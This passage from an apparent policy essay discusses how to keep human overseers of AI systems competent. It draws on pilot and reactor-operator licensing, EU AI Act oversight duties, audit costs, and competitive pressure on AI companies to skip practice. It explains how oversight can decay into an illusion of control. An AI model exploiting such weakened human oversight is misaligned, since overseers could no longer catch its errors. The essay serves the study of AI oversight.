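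American airline pilots must also have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, and must take regular checks, usually in a simulator. The landings maintain aircraft handling, a skill Casner's pilots had mostly kept anyway. Counting landings can't reveal a decline in mental skills such as navigation. Similarly, a hospital that required radiologists to read 50 scans a month without AI could miss a decline in their ability to read difficult scans if all 50 were routine.

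These licensing systems suggest that an industry can make skilled people practice and take tests for decades, even when the machines they supervise seldom fail. But they would be hard to copy in AI development. Bodkin and colleagues point out that licensing examiners test people on engineered systems whose principles are well known, while AI models are much less well understood. Power plants also change slowly, so an exam can stay useful for years, whereas an exam on an AI company's systems might be out of date within months.

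An AI company loses more to practice than a hospital does. A radiologist who spends two hours of a 40-hour week reading old scans gives up 5 percent of her time. If an engineer produces 45 times as much code with AI and works without it one day in ten, she gives up almost 10 percent of her output. Her company would still get about 40 times as much code from her as in 2024, so the loss looks small unless the company compares itself with a rival that doesn't make its engineers practice.

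### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret outputs correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organizations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

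The Act originally scheduled these duties to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

Unlike the licensing rules for reactor operators, the Act does not specify how much an overseer must understand or how to test that understanding. A hospital could give its radiologists a training course and the power to overrule the model without ever finding out whether they catch its errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

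In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that current rules assume people are already capable of oversight and don't help them learn it. They want schools, professional courses and adult education to teach it, and expect this to last longer and cost less than rules that need constant revision. The paper gives no figures for either cost. Most of what they want to teach is general, such as how to reflect on one's motives and question a source, and would not enable a radiologist to tell a scar from a tumor.

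Article 14 would also do little about AI companies' own research, because it covers high-risk uses such as medical devices, not the agents that write a company's code. Bodkin and colleagues note that rules which take effect only when a developer releases a model miss the risks that arise during development. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to let them test what its staff understand.

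### Who pays for competence

An audit itself takes a modest amount of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that their pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of bringing the auditors in. That is about 45 hours of auditors' time and 7 hours of staff time per audit. The estimate also leaves out the time staff have to spend throughout the year reading and thinking about the work so that they can answer the auditors' questions. A failed audit could also delay a product.

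The benefit of time spent keeping a team competent is easy to overlook because it consists mostly of failures that don't happen. Suppose this time prevents one serious failure every ten years on average. A manager who stops paying for it has a 90 percent chance of getting through the first year without such a failure, and a 59 percent chance of getting through the first five. By then the manager may have been promoted for saving money. The records will also look good, since the team will still be approving the model's work, probably faster than before.

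Competition makes this worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A company in that position has little reason to adopt an audit that can halt its releases while its rivals carry on. Licensing avoids this problem in aviation and nuclear power because every operator must pay for the training, so none gains an advantage by skipping it.

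Somebody also has to take the blame when oversight fails. If the blame falls on the radiologist who approved the finding, the hospital can save money by giving her 300 findings a day and still hold her responsible. Lin and colleagues argue that responsibility should go with control, so an organization that makes proper checking impossible should answer for the result. That would give hospitals a financial reason to care whether their overseers are competent. When an organization can't keep its people above the threshold, Lin and colleagues say it should redesign the system, narrow the person's role or move responsibility to someone who can carry it.

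An organization with a limited budget should fund practice before extraction, because practice is cheaper and people need ordinary skill before they can use anything extracted from a model. Extraction becomes worthwhile once the model's decisions often depend on things that practice can't teach, such as why a training recipe works.

Extraction also needs funding from someone other than the hospital, which usually can't look inside a model that it rents from another company. The developer can, and it has some reason to, because the same research may reveal faults that it can fix. Thousands of hospitals could then use the results, so the cost per hospital would be small. But turning the results into lessons and testing them on radiologists is further work that would mostly benefit hospitals and their patients. The developer has less reason to pay for this work, especially since the lessons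 would teach its customers when to reject its product's findings.
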